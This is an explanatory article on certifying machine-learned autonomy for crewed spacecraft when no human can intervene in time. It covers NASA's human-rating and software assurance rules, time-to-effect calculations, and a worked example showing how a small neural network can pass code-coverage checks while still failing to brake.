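# Assuring Machine-Learned Autonomy in Crewed Spacecraft and Other Systems Where No One Can Take Over in Time

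## When nobody can take over in time

When spacecraft software fails, a person can usually take over. A controller on Earth can send a new command, or an astronaut can switch off the faulty system and fly by hand. In some situations nobody can, because the harm would be done before anyone could notice the fault and respond. The software then has to work without human backup, so NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the companies that build for them have to decide beforehand whether to trust it. That decision has become harder as engineers have begun to propose, and sometimes fly, components whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The Keck Institute for Space Studies scheduled a symposium for October 2026, *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, partly to identify where control from Earth and testing are no longer adequate.

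How much a spacecraft depends on its software varies with what it is doing. A satellite in a stable orbit can usually wait for help. When its software detects a problem, the satellite shuts down nonessential systems and enters safe mode. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, a craft in safe mode should hold its temperature and orientation steady, take in more power than it uses, be able to send a signal and accept commands, and need no immediate instructions to stay healthy. The Jupiter probe Juno entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, during a close pass of the planet. SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reports that it lost the use of its instruments for the rest of the pass and that its team had it working again within the week. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter stayed in safe mode much longer, from August until 8 December 2009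 (JPL, *Spacecraft Out of Safe Mode*, 2009).

A lander halfway down has no such state to fall back on. It is descending with limited propellant, so it would crash if it shut down and waited for advice. NASA's draft handbook on fault management (2012) lists launch, orbit insertion and docking among the critical events that usually need a "fail-operational" response, which keeps the function going, rather than a "fail-safe" response, which stops it. Even a satellite that can now wait for help in orbit once had a single chance to fire its engine to get there. Whether a spacecraft can stop and wait therefore depends more on the phase of flight than on the kind of machine.

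### The basic terms

NASA's technical standard for human-rating (the process by which the agency judges that a space system can safely carry people) gives "automated" and "autonomous" narrower meanings than they have in ordinary speech (NASA, 2023). Control is automated when a machine exercises it instead of a human, and a spacecraft is autonomous when it can operate without any support from Earth. A spacecraft can have either property without the other. Astronauts who steer by hand behind the Moon, out of radio contact, are flying an autonomous spacecraft whose steering is not automated. When a computer in a control centre steers a satellite by radio, the steering is automated but the satellite is not autonomous.

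A hazard is a condition that could cause harm. A leaking propellant tank is a hazard even if nothing has caught fire. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that evidence comes from verification and validation. If a lander's radar has to measure height to within a metre, verification checks that it does, and validation checks whether that is accurate enough for landing on that terrain. Certification is a formal decision by an authority, based on assurance. Before a system's first flight with a crew, NASA's Administrator signs a documented authorisation to operate it within set limits on defined missions.

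### Neural networks, in training and in use

Most of the trained components that engineers propose for spacecraft are neural networks, which are long calculations containing many adjustable numbers called weights. For a lander, the inputs might be the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and the outputs a safety score for each patch of ground. The program multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function (a common one turns negative values into zero) and repeats this through many layers.

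The weights come from training. Engineers run the network on examples with known answers, and an algorithm measures the error, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process, often millions of times. Nobody writes a rule for what a boulder looks like. In use, the network calculates outputs from inputs, and its weights stay the same unless the designers let training continue in flight. A network whose weights no longer change is called "frozen".

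A frozen network can be entirely deterministic, giving the same score every time the same image goes through the same arithmetic in the same order. Engineers can then reproduce an output they have already seen, but determinism does not tell them the output for an image they have never tried. If a conventional routine raises an alarm when tank pressure passes a limit, an engineer can read the limit in the code and test on both sides of it. The corresponding boundary in a network depends on all the weights together, so an engineer cannot read it in the code. Testers cannot try every input either. A greyscale picture 100 pixels square, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms, a number about 24,000 digits long. Nearly all of those are noise that no camera would ever record, but the realistic images that could cause trouble, such as those with dust on the lens or a low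 sun over an unfamiliar kind of rock, are hard to list in advance.

### The time condition

A person can act as the fallback for a function only if the whole response fits into the time available:

time to detect + time to communicate + time to decide + time to act ≤ time to effect

Time to effect is the interval between the onset of a fault and the harm it causes if nobody and nothing intervenes. NASA's fault-management engineers often call it "time to criticality". *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes a race between the effects of a failure and the response to it, and includes the time needed for detection, diagnosis, decision and response. The time needed to send the report and receive the command also counts. The response ends when it has worked, which may be well after somebody presses the button.

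A launch abort can leave very little time to respond. On 29 July 1960, the uncrewed Mercury-Atlas 1 failed in flight. It carried a new abort-sensing system that engineers were monitoring but had not yet connected to trigger an abort. *Evolution of Abort Management of Crewed Launch Vehicles* (Herbella, Mingee and Heinsheimer, 2011) reports that the system produced its abort signal one second before the booster exploded. People need about a quarter of a second to respond to a light they are waiting for, but about one or two seconds when a warning is unexpected and requires a choice.

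Escaping also takes time. The abort motor on Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, accelerates the crew module from rest to 400–500 mph in two seconds, according to NASA. If that acceleration is roughly steady, an automatic abort with one second of warning would put about 50 metres between the crew and the explosion. If an astronaut took half of that second to trigger the abort, the distance would be only about 12 metres. An astronaut with ordinary reactions would not trigger it before the explosion.

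Engineers can detect a failure sooner by tightening alarm limits, but tighter limits also abort more healthy flights. Hanson, Hill and Beard, in *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis*, set alarm limits for Ares I, a crew launcher that NASA later cancelled. They placed the limits on the rocket's rotation and pointing errors above anything that simulated healthy flights produced, aiming for about one false abort in a million flights. If readings stay correlated over about 2,000 feet of a 200,000-foot climb, the flight offers a hundred separate chances of a false alarm, so each can carry a risk of at most one in a hundred million. The first limits assumed that the simulated values followed a bell curve. When the team re-ran 2,000 healthy flights, changing only the random numbers, some of them triggered aborts. The engineers then fitted the extreme values separately and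 added margin by judgment where even that fit was poor.

For a lunar landing watched from Earth, the communication term starts to matter. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a radio signal takes 1.3 seconds each way. A lander in the last stage of its descent, moving down at a steady two metres per second, sinks five metres during the signal's round trip alone. If a controller needs three seconds to recognise a problem and choose a response, and the lander needs one second to carry it out, the total is 6.6 seconds, or 13 metres. The controller can therefore help if a boulder comes into view at 30 metres, which leaves 15 seconds, but not if a thruster sticks at 10 metres, which leaves five at most. An astronaut on board with the same reactions avoids the signal delay and can help down to about eight metres.

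At Mars, the communication delay is much longer than the other delays in taking over. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions. NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed inside airbags in 2004, could have drifted sideways in the wind faster than the airbags could withstand. A system called DIMES photographed the ground during the descent and tracked a feature between pictures to calculate the sideways speed, so that rockets could cancel it. It had 20 seconds to do this, according to Prokop, Dorney and colleagues in *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*. Even with Mars at its closest, a message to Earth and a reply would have taken about 18 times as long.

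The requirements for DIMES allowed it to give no estimate in up to 10% of cases, but a wrong estimate in fewer than 0.1%, because a wrong estimate could wreck a landing that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Three ways a human fallback fails

Some events happen too fast for anyone to take over. Prokop and colleagues name engine combustion, nozzle steering and propellant mixing as sources of rapidly spreading failure on the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that carries Orion. Hanson and colleagues divide launch failures into those that leave plenty of time, those that kill the crew whatever anyone does, and a large group in between where a quick enough abort would work. For loss of control, they simply assumed that a machine would make the decision to abort.

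Designers have long divided the work along this line. Apollo's Saturn V aborted automatically if two or more engines lost thrust or the rocket rotated too quickly, and the crew judged other problems from their displays. The automatic mode switched off 100 seconds after liftoff. *Application of Fault Management Theory* (Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson) describes a similar scheme for the SLS. If the failure is urgent, software in the capsule starts the abort at once. If the rocket is flying stably but will not reach orbit, the crew choose when to abort, and generally have between a few seconds and a few minutes to do so. Automatic aborts have saved lives. When a Soyuz rocket broke up in 2018 with two people aboard, the escape system detected the failure and pulled them clear without waiting for them to act. They landed safely 19 minutes and 41 seconds after launch, according to Aerospace America.

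It is worth keeping people involved wherever they have time to act. In December 1965 the engines of Gemini VI ignited and then shut down on the pad. Flight rules called for the two astronauts to eject, because nobody could be sure the rocket was still securely held. Wally Schirra had felt no movement and decided not to eject. Herbella and colleagues report that the rocket flew successfully three days later.

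The people who would take over can also be too far away or out of contact. Putting a crew on board can solve this problem. Apollo astronauts could navigate with a sextant if the radio failed. Orion has software for a similar purpose, which photographs the Moon or the Earth and works out range and bearing from the size and position of the disc. A crew landing on Mars could likewise take over from controllers who are many minutes away. But at launch, even strapped in with the abort control within reach, the same crew would be too slow for most of the failures that matter. The practical reason to distinguish "autonomous" from "automated" is that a spacecraft that needs no help from Earth may still need its crew, and some faults happen too fast for the crew to help.

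Finally, the right people may be in the right place but unable to act. NASA's human-rating standard allows for times when the crew is unavailable, and calls for people elsewhere, normally in mission control, to be able to monitor and operate the craft where safety requires it. This is reasonable for a capsule left empty in lunar orbit while its crew walk on the surface, but it fails on the way to Mars, where a sleeping crew and a control centre 20 minutes away by radio may both miss the same fault.

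Incapacity is worse, because the fault itself can cause it. A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves people about ten seconds of useful consciousness, after which they cannot take over. Even a crew that is awake and healthy cannot respond to a fault it doesn't know about. If no instrument shows the fault, the time to detect it has no upper limit and the other terms hardly matter. For this reason, the same standard requires spacecraft to detect faults in critical systems and announce them.

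Designers can also lengthen the time to effect. Safe mode does this for the satellite by turning a fault that might have done harm in hours into one that can wait for months, so it no longer matters much whether the operators are asleep. A lunar lander with enough propellant left may be able to gain time by climbing back to orbit, but a Mars lander under its parachute has no such option.

For the lander, then, people have to make the decision before the flight. On the SLS, engineers settle in advance which failures call for an immediate abort, and Lo and colleagues point out that a wrong choice is a design error. Prokop and colleagues report more than 200 fault-management algorithms, which engineers had to check against more than 1,600 failure scenarios and 30,000 ways for parts to fail. Somebody wrote down each of those responses, which nobody does for a trained network.

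## What rules for crewed spacecraft demand of automation

NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft apply to both programmed and machine-learned software, so a trained network would have to meet the same requirements as the programmed abort triggers on the SLS. The rules cover when software must act alone, when people may overrule it, and what must protect the crew if it is wrong. Some of these requirements are much harder for a trained network to meet than others.

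### Who certifies a spacecraft

NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), usually cited as NPR 8705.2, sets out how a programme obtains the Administrator's certification, which it must keep for the life of the system. In December 2023 NASA copied the document's technical requirements, unchanged, into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, so that a later revision of NPR 8705.2 could leave them out. The clause numbers below refer to the standard.

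A separate document, HEOMD-003, covers crewed systems for missions beyond low Earth orbit that NPR 8705.2 does not govern, such as lunar landers and surface habitats. Its current version, Revision B, is *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024). Most of its requirements match the standard's, but the Associate Administrator, NASA's senior civil servant, grants the certification. Orion and the SLS stay under NPR 8705.2, so a crewed mission to the lunar surface would be subject to both documents.

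In 2010, NASA avoided calling commercial capsules "human-rated" because a certificate covers only defined missions. Spaceflight Now reported a spokesman's explanation that people might think a capsule certified for trips to the space station was safe to fly to the Moon or Mars. According to SpaceRef, agency policy at the time required human-rating only for systems NASA developed itself. NASA still based its certification of the commercial capsules on NPR 8705.2.

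Under HEOMD-003, a programme assembles 23 items of evidence over a series of reviews, including hazard and human-error analyses, flight-test results, and tests in which engineers inject faults into critical software. If a fast-moving phase of flight has no abort option and no backup, the programme has to justify their absence. Bayt prefers an uncrewed test flight before a crewed one, but accepts that this may not be feasible for every phase. The Technical Authorities, who are engineering, safety and medical officials funded independently of the programme, must agree to any exemption from the failure-tolerance rules, other than those for basic structure. The director of the Johnson Space Center also has to agree, and accepts the risk to the crew.

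NPR 8705.2 was originally due to expire in July 2022, but NASA extended it to July 2025. The agency's list of human-rating documents shows no later version, and a catalogue of standards lists the first edition of the 2023 standard as the most current. When NASA issued that standard, it had accepted many comments from its own experts but deferred them to a future revision that would account for its lunar plans and commercial partners.

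### Why a low risk estimate is not enough

NASA limits the probability of losing a crew, and a programme has to show by analysis that its system is within the limit (clause 4.2.2). An agency overview of human-rating gives a maximum of 1 in 500 for an ascent or descent. No programme could fly often enough to demonstrate this. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 500, the chance of completing *n* flights without a loss would be 0.998<sup>*n*</sup>, which does not fall to 5% until about 1,500 flights, and the Space Shuttle made 135. Analysts therefore calculate the risk from estimates of how often each part fails and how likely each failure is to kill the crew.

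The calculation is worth doing because it shows which risks dominate, lets engineers compare designs, and can expose a design that is plainly too dangerous. But it leaves out any cause of failure that the analysts have not thought of. Suppose they calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000 and have missed a software error that would kill the crew once in 300 flights. The true risk is then about 1 in 230, more than twice the limit, even if every number in the model is correct.

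Software errors are particularly hard to put into such a model. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing a large batch. But a software error gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, so its frequency depends on how often a flight meets those conditions, which engineers may not have foreseen. HEOMD-003 has programmes divide the loss-of-crew requirement into reliability targets for hardware, and deals with software failures mainly through design.

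For these reasons NASA treats the probability as only one part of the case for safety. The programme also has to list the main risks, explain how it controls them, and show that escape would work in the conditions and time available during an accident. Good performance by a network in a million simulated launches would improve the estimate, but the programme would still have to explain what protects the crew in situations the simulations didn't cover.

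### When the software is wrong

A crewed spacecraft must be able to suffer at least one failure without a catastrophic event (clause 4.3.1). A catastrophic event is a death, a permanent disability, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could lead to either. Some parts cannot have a spare, such as the wall of a pressure vessel, which is exempt if it has enough extra strength and the programme follows approved standards.

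Duplicating every component does not by itself satisfy the clause. Two identical computers protect against a burnt-out chip, but if their program mishandles an unexpected condition, both will mishandle it. Dissimilar redundancy, in which the backup is built differently from the primary, can help with such shared faults as long as the two are properly separated. As an example of poor separation, NASA describes backups whose power cables all run through one conduit, where a single cut would disable them all.

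When every computer running the same program stops at once, comparing their outputs does not help, because there is no healthy one to switch to. The preferred answer in HEOMD-003 is another way of performing the function, possibly with different software. If there is time, the crew or the system can instead restart or repair the software before any harm occurs. A restart that takes 30 seconds may be acceptable on the way to the Moon, but not 10 metres above its surface in a lander descending at two metres per second. Bayt calls phases when recovery would come too late "blackout zones". A programme that cannot provide a backup for these phases may ask to accept the risk, but must support the request with evidence of how it developed and checked the software.

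Clause 4.3.5 requires a way to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software, where that behaviour would be catastrophic. NASA requires this because engineers can rarely prove complex software free of such behaviour, however carefully they develop and test it. The protection must suit the phase of flight and the time to effect. Hazardous behaviour includes wrong outputs, such as an incorrect height from a landing program that is still running, so detecting software crashes is not enough.

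NASA's *Key Considerations When Developing Avionics for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) describes other ways for onboard electronics to fail. A component may send data too late or in the wrong order, or send a command that nothing triggered. It may also send different values to different computers, leaving them with conflicting information about what has happened. If any of these failures could be catastrophic, designers must mitigate it or document and justify an exception.

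The rules make similar allowances for human error. A spacecraft must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an astronaut or controller without a catastrophe, even after something else has failed (clauses 4.3.3 and 4.3.4). A programme therefore cannot deal with unreliable software simply by putting a person in control.

### Who must be able to take control

Clause 4.3.9 requires any function whose loss would be catastrophic to be able to operate without Earth, since a broken radio link would otherwise be enough to kill the crew. The clause lets the crew do the work themselves, in keeping with NASA's definition of "autonomous". *Autonomous Operation*, a page in NASA's software handbook, also says that the spacecraft must be able to make itself safe if the crew are absent or incapacitated, but this is guidance and is not in the clause.

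HEOMD-003 does require this for one manoeuvre. Once a crew have started their ascent from the Moon, the vehicle must be able to finish it without help from them or from Earth, because the forces of the ascent may leave them unable to give commands. However, HEOMD-003 allows control of some slowly developing hazards to depend on Earth when the crew have another spacecraft that can take them home.

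The crew must be able to override high-level automation, such as software that starts an abort or changes the flight mode, unless the change to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe (clause 4.4.2). The exception exists because a handover takes time and can disturb what the vehicle is doing. An astronaut who takes over during a long coast has minutes to work out where the craft is pointing, but one who takes over a lander halfway through a sharp turn near the ground could crash it while still reading the instruments, even if the software had been about to make a mistake. The programme and the Technical Authorities decide how to apply the clause and record their decision in the certification plan.

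Clause 4.5.1 requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's path and orientation manually. NASA regards this as fundamental to survival, because the crew need a way to fly a different path if the guidance software chooses a bad one. Ideally they would have a separate flight control system. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the guidance, which decides where to go, and send commands directly to the flight controls, which operate the thrusters. A menu of paths chosen by the guidance software does not meet the requirement. The clause exempts roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, where the rocket must stay so close to its planned path to avoid breaking up that a pilot could only follow the guidance.

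An uncrewed spacecraft approaching a crewed one could hit it, so the crew must be able to monitor the approaching craft's path and at least tell it to stop, continue or break away (clause 4.6.1). HEOMD-003 extends the crew's control past docking, until the crew or the system has made the uncrewed craft's steering safe and the joined craft can hold its orientation.

During launch, the rules require the spacecraft to monitor the rocket and start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because there is too little time to wait for a person to act (clause 4.7.1.3). The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start an abort, since they may know about a problem that the automatic system has not detected. If range safety officers send a command to destroy a stray rocket, the abort must start automatically, and the rocket must not explode until the capsule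 has had time to get away.

Across these clauses, NASA gives control to whoever can use it in time. The spacecraft may receive help from Earth but must not depend on it for survival, and the crew can override the software wherever a handover is safe. Where a handover is unsafe, the crew lose the right to override, but the programme must still protect against hazardous software. That protection has to come from something faster than a person, such as a second piece of software or a physical limit on what the first can do.

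### A network that triggers aborts

Suppose engineers train a network on simulated launches to recognise an approaching explosion from engine pressures, vibration and rotation, and connect it to the capsule's abort motor. Clause 4.7.1.3 allows this because it requires an automatic trigger but lets the programme choose what to monitor. NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements* lists 14 clauses of the standard as software requirements, but not the automatic-abort clause. The network would still be critical software, because the standard's definition includes any software whose behaviour could lead to an abort.

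The network might miss a real failure or abort a healthy flight, and a backup can reduce one of these errors while making the other more common. Suppose engineers add a conventional trigger with fixed limits, the network and the backup each miss one real failure in 50, and their errors are independent. If either can start the abort, the system misses only one real failure in 2,500, but the capsule is exposed to false alarms from both. If both must agree, false aborts become much rarer, but the system misses about one real failure in 25. A faulty sensor shared by both triggers would undo the benefit of either arrangement.

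The crew can help with slow failures by starting the abort themselves, but they can do less about a false abort. Clause 4.4.2 names automated abort as something they should be able to override, but they can't safely reverse it once the motor has pulled the capsule off the rocket. They would have to disable the automatic trigger beforehand, which would leave them unprotected against a sudden explosion. The hazard analysis determines whether clause 4.3.5 requires further protection against false aborts. A false abort may end only the mission if the capsule separates cleanly and lands under its parachutes, but it could kill the crew if the capsule separates at a bad moment.

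The programme also could not use a very good network to justify a less reliable rocket. NASA does not count launch-abort systems towards failure tolerance (clause 4.3.2), because they rescue the crew from an explosion but do not prevent it.

### A network that steers a docking

Suppose a network steers an uncrewed cargo ship towards a crewed station by estimating distance and direction from camera images. Clause 4.6.1 gives the station's crew the power to stop the ship, and the time condition determines how long that power is useful. If the ship is closing at 10 centimetres per second, and the crew need four seconds to notice an error and send a command, it travels 40 centimetres before it starts to brake. If its thrusters then slow it by two centimetres per second each second, it travels another 25 centimetres before it stops, or 65 in total. The command therefore prevents a collision if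 the error begins two metres from the station, but not if it begins half a metre away. The crew have less time if the error makes the ship speed up.

The crew also need to know that something is wrong. If their screen shows the network's estimate of the distance, and that estimate is 20 metres when the true distance is 2, they will see 20. A separate measurement, such as one from a laser rangefinder, would let them catch the error. A programme that relied on the crew to mitigate bad steering under clause 4.3.5 would struggle to defend a design without such a measurement.

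In a crewed capsule, clause 4.5.1 would apply as well, and its effect depends on how much the network does. If the network only chooses the path, the pilot can bypass it and command the flight controls directly. If it also selects which thrusters to fire, the pilot's commands might still pass through it, in which case the minimum form of manual control would not let the pilot avoid its errors. The separate control system that NASA prefers would then be safer. If the crew's survival depended on docking, the network would also have to run on board, because running it in a control centre would fail clause 4.3.9.

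### The space station's rules for computers

The International Space Station and the Soyuz are exempt from NPR 8705.2, which applies to foreign spacecraft only by agreement. NASA still requires every visiting craft to meet the station's interface requirements, even if it has a human-rating certificate. The station's rules therefore applied to ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo ship that docked there by itself five times between 2008 and 2014. The International Space Station Program's *Safety Requirements Document* (2009) explicitly covers ESA's flight hardware and has an appendix on how the partner agencies implement it.

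For software, the International Space Station Program's *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements* (SSP 50038) sets the minimum requirements for computers that control systems on the station, and participants must implement it. NASA's software handbook describes the resulting safety analysis as rigorous. Such analyses usually begin by sorting functions into those that must operate and those that must not. On a cargo spacecraft, for example, the brakes must work during the approach, and the main thrusters must not fire by accident after docking.

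Engineers use inhibits to keep a function from operating by accident. Inhibits are separate barriers, such as switches between a thruster valve and its power supply, and several must fail before an accident can happen. But if one program controls all the switches, a single error can turn them all on, so the analysis has to check that software does not undermine their independence. NASA's general rules for safety-critical software similarly require that no single software event or action can start an identified hazard.

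This distinction is useful for a learned component. Engineers can stop a network from firing the thrusters after docking by cutting power to the thrusters, without knowing how the network calculates its commands. Braking is harder to protect because if the network fails to brake, cutting power won't help, and the ship needs another controller that can brake.

### Whether the rules forbid learning

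None of the clauses forbids a learned component. The closest thing to a prohibition is HEOMD-003's requirement for a plan to keep the system in its "as-certified" condition to the end of its life. A frozen network can meet this requirement, because its weights are as easy to check and preserve as any other file. A network that kept training during the mission would soon differ from the one NASA had certified. If engineers retrained a network between missions, managers and the Technical Authorities would have to evaluate the change and might require a new certification.

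NASA's handbook checklist *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions* calls for every use of AI in a crewed mission's flight software to be approved before deployment, and for evidence that any confidence level displayed for a critical decision is correct. If a neural network used for docking reports 99% confidence in each of 10,000 distance estimates, about 9,900 of them should be right. Engineers can test this in simulation, but the result may not hold when sunlight strikes the camera at an angle the simulation didn't include.

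The checklist also calls for tests that exercise every decision in safety-critical code. This is reasonable for a program with many written conditions, but a neural network can pass such tests while its behaviour remains largely unexamined.

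## How flight software is approved, and why trained networks do not fit

NASA requires projects to test every decision in safety-critical code, on robotic missions as well as crewed ones. *NASA Software Engineering Requirements* (NASA, 2022), or NPR 7150.2D, sets out this rule. Its companion, the *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA, 2022), or NASA-STD-8739.8B, covers how safety staff check that a project has followed the requirements. NPR 7150.2D expires on 8 March 2027. In May 2026 NASA referred to a plan for a successor, NPR 7150.2E, but in mid-November its software handbook still listed 7150.2D as the current edition.

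The rules for approving flight software assume that people write down what a program should do and then write code that does it. Most of the checks compare the code with those written requirements. A neural network's behavior depends mainly on weights set during training rather than on code that a person wrote, and sometimes nobody can write down exactly what the network should do.

### How much checking a program needs

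NASA sorts software into six classes by its use, from class A, which has the most requirements, to class F, which has the fewest. Class A is for human spaceflight and includes software for abort selection, docking, life support and some mission control computers. It must come from an organisation rated at least level 3 on CMMI, an industry scale of how well organisations manage development. Class B is for uncrewed spacecraft and large NASA aircraft, and class C includes mission support and small satellites. Classes D and E are for research, and class F is for office systems.

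The project decides separately, based on its hazard analysis, whether software is safety-critical. Under NASA-STD-8739.8B, software is safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage after something has gone wrong, or detects and corrects a potentially hazardous state. A network that only monitors for hazards and triggers the response would therefore count. NASA's *Requirements Mapping Matrix* applies the strictest code checks to safety-critical software in classes A to D. Class E cannot include safety-critical software. Engineers may build a prototype network under class E, but they have to move it to a higher class before they test it in flight.

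European space projects use standards from ECSS, a cooperative effort of ESA, national agencies and industry associations. ECSS-E-ST-40C (ECSS, 2025) covers software engineering, and ECSS-Q-ST-80C, *Software product assurance* (ECSS, 2025), covers the checks on it. Both current revisions date from 30 April 2025. Each software function has a criticality category from A to D, based on the worst harm it could cause, from catastrophic down to minor or negligible. A European satellite with no crew can therefore carry category A software, whereas NASA's class A always means human spaceflight. ECSS defines software in categories A, B and C as critical.

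The 2017 edition of ECSS-Q-ST-80C allowed a project to put software one criticality category lower if separate hardware, other software or an operating procedure could prevent the harm from its failure. If the backup was software, it took the original, higher category. A network with a trusted backup would face lighter requirements than the same network alone. ECSS (2024) covers machine learning in a separate, non-binding handbook.

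### What the checks are meant to find

Suppose a cargo ship approaching a space station is required to keep its closing speed in centimetres per second at or below its distance in metres. At 20 metres, for example, the limit is 20 cm/s. A programmer might write this as a single decision to brake if the speed is above the limit and a maintenance flag is off. The flag is not in the requirement, but somebody added it so that technicians could run the software on the ground without firing the thrusters.

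Traceability should catch this. For software in classes A to C, the team must record links from each software requirement up to the system requirement and the hazards behind it, and down to the design, code and tests. An engineer can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, or up from the code to find behaviour that nobody asked for, such as the flag.

Code coverage gives engineers a second chance to find it. The tests come from the requirement, so one has the ship going too fast and another has it within the limit. Engineers then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. For safety-critical software, NASA requires 100% coverage under modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. The flag was off in both tests, so coverage falls short. NASA lists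 four possible reasons for such a gap: a missing requirement, a missing test, code that serves no purpose, or code meant for another configuration. Someone has to find out which reason applies, and that matters more than the coverage percentage.

MC/DC needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but 11 well-chosen tests can be enough. It is still expensive: Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts verification at about 88% of the cost of developing life-critical aviation software, against about half for consumer software. For software in general, NASA's handbook suggests full MC/DC only for class A, with the Technical Authority agreeing a figure for the other classes. The 2009 edition of ECSS-E-ST-40C had the same arrangement for its category A.

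NASA also limits the cyclomatic complexity of safety-critical components to 15. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, usually one more than the number of decisions in it. The limit keeps each component small enough for someone to test and understand. A project can exceed the limit, or fall short of the coverage requirement, if it justifies the exception and obtains a waiver.

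Finally, NASA's highest-priority projects, which include crewed spaceflight, must have independent verification and validation. The people who do it are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. They run their own tests of every software requirement connected with a hazard, and they compare the code with the requirements to confirm that the code contains nothing the requirements do not call for. This helps catch mistakes that the developers would repeat in their own tests because they misunderstood a requirement.

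### The same checks on a small network

Now suppose engineers replace the programmed decision with a network that has two neurons between its inputs and its output. (A neuron is one of the sums described earlier, with negative values turned into zero.) Real weights would be untidy decimals, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow:

margin neuron = max(0, speed − distance)

high-speed neuron = max(0, speed − 30)

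score = margin neuron − 2 × high-speed neuron

The ship brakes if the score is above zero.

| Distance (m) | Speed (cm/s) | Margin neuron | High-speed neuron | Score | Command | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Do not brake | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Brake | Yes |
| 10 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 15 | Brake | Yes |
| 10 | 55 | 45 | 25 | −5 | Do not brake | No |

The code for this is a few nested loops that multiply and add, a step that replaces negative values with zero, and a comparison at the end. The first two tests in the table run every line and produce both outcomes of every decision. Since each decision contains only one condition, they also achieve 100% MC/DC. The cyclomatic complexity is about six, and would still be about six with a million neurons, because the same loops would process them. The network passes the coverage and complexity checks but fails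 to brake at 55 cm/s, 10 metres from the station, where the thrusters described earlier could still have stopped the spacecraft in about 7.6 metres.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) also objects that 100% structural coverage is too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of lines of code, requiring the tests to activate each neuron at least once. The 35 cm/s test achieves full coverage by that measure too, and the answer is still correct. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe considers this kind of coverage easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

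NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the software handbook, accepts that traditional code coverage does not apply to networks. It suggests showing that each component of the network affects the output. The 35 cm/s test shows this for the high-speed neuron, which lowers the score from 25 to 15. However, the neuron's effect is harmless at 35 cm/s but dangerous at 55 cm/s.

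Such a neuron could arise by accident. If every training example had a speed below 30 cm/s, the high-speed neuron would have output zero on all of them. The usual training algorithm adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. This neuron's weights contributed nothing, so they would keep their random initial values, and the network would still give the right answer on every example.

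Traceability fails for a related reason. In the programmed version, an engineer can point to the comparison between speed and limit and name the requirement it implements. No requirement explains why the high-speed neuron's output is multiplied by −2. In a larger network, even the useful weights could not be explained this way, because retraining from different random values would usually produce different weights that worked about equally well. Cofer concludes that traceability objectives are irrelevant to a network's weights, since none of them represents a design choice. An independent team could check the training program, the data and the loops line by line, but it could not establish that the software contains only the behaviour in the requirements, as NASA asks it to do with ordinary code.

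### The training data as specification

The network's mistake in the docking example is easy to recognise because the requirement fits in a sentence. Engineers cannot write such a sentence for many of the jobs they want to give to networks. Goodloe considers software that identifies birds in photographs, and asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. The software has only gigabytes of labelled pictures to learn from, and those are not a specification. A lander that must avoid boulders presents the same difficulty. A requirement can give the size of rock to avoid, but not the patterns of light and shadow that such a rock produces in a camera.

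The training examples take the place of written requirements. Goodloe writes that in machine learning "the data is the algorithm". If the people labelling the examples mark a half-buried rock as safe ground, the network learns to classify it as safe ground. If no picture shows a low sun, the network has not been trained to handle long shadows. In an ordinary project, these faults would be a wrong requirement and a missing one, but here reviewers have to look for them in the data set.

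NASA's handbook treats training and test data, weights and assumptions as part of the software product, so the project must archive them, control their versions and validate them. Some of this already follows from NPR 7150.2D, which covers data and models as well as code, and requires acceptance tests for any uploaded data that changes how a spacecraft's software behaves. New weights are data of this kind, even if the code that uses them has not changed.

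It is easier to preserve a data set than to know whether it is complete. A code coverage report shows which code the tests missed, but not which photographs are missing from the data. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, point out that even full code coverage reveals little about how a system responds to rare inputs, and that accidents tend to involve several conditions at once, as when a car's camera failed to recognise a white truck. Suppose a team names ten features of a landing scene, such as sun angle, slope and dust, and gives each one five settings. There are nearly ten million complete combinations but only 1,125 pairs of settings, so the team can check that its data contains every pair. This check cannot reveal a feature that the team did not think to list.

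### How much testing can show

If engineers can't read the network's behaviour from its code, they can run it many times and count the failures. The calculation that gave about 1,500 flights for a crew-loss risk of 1 in 500 works for any failure probability *p*. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

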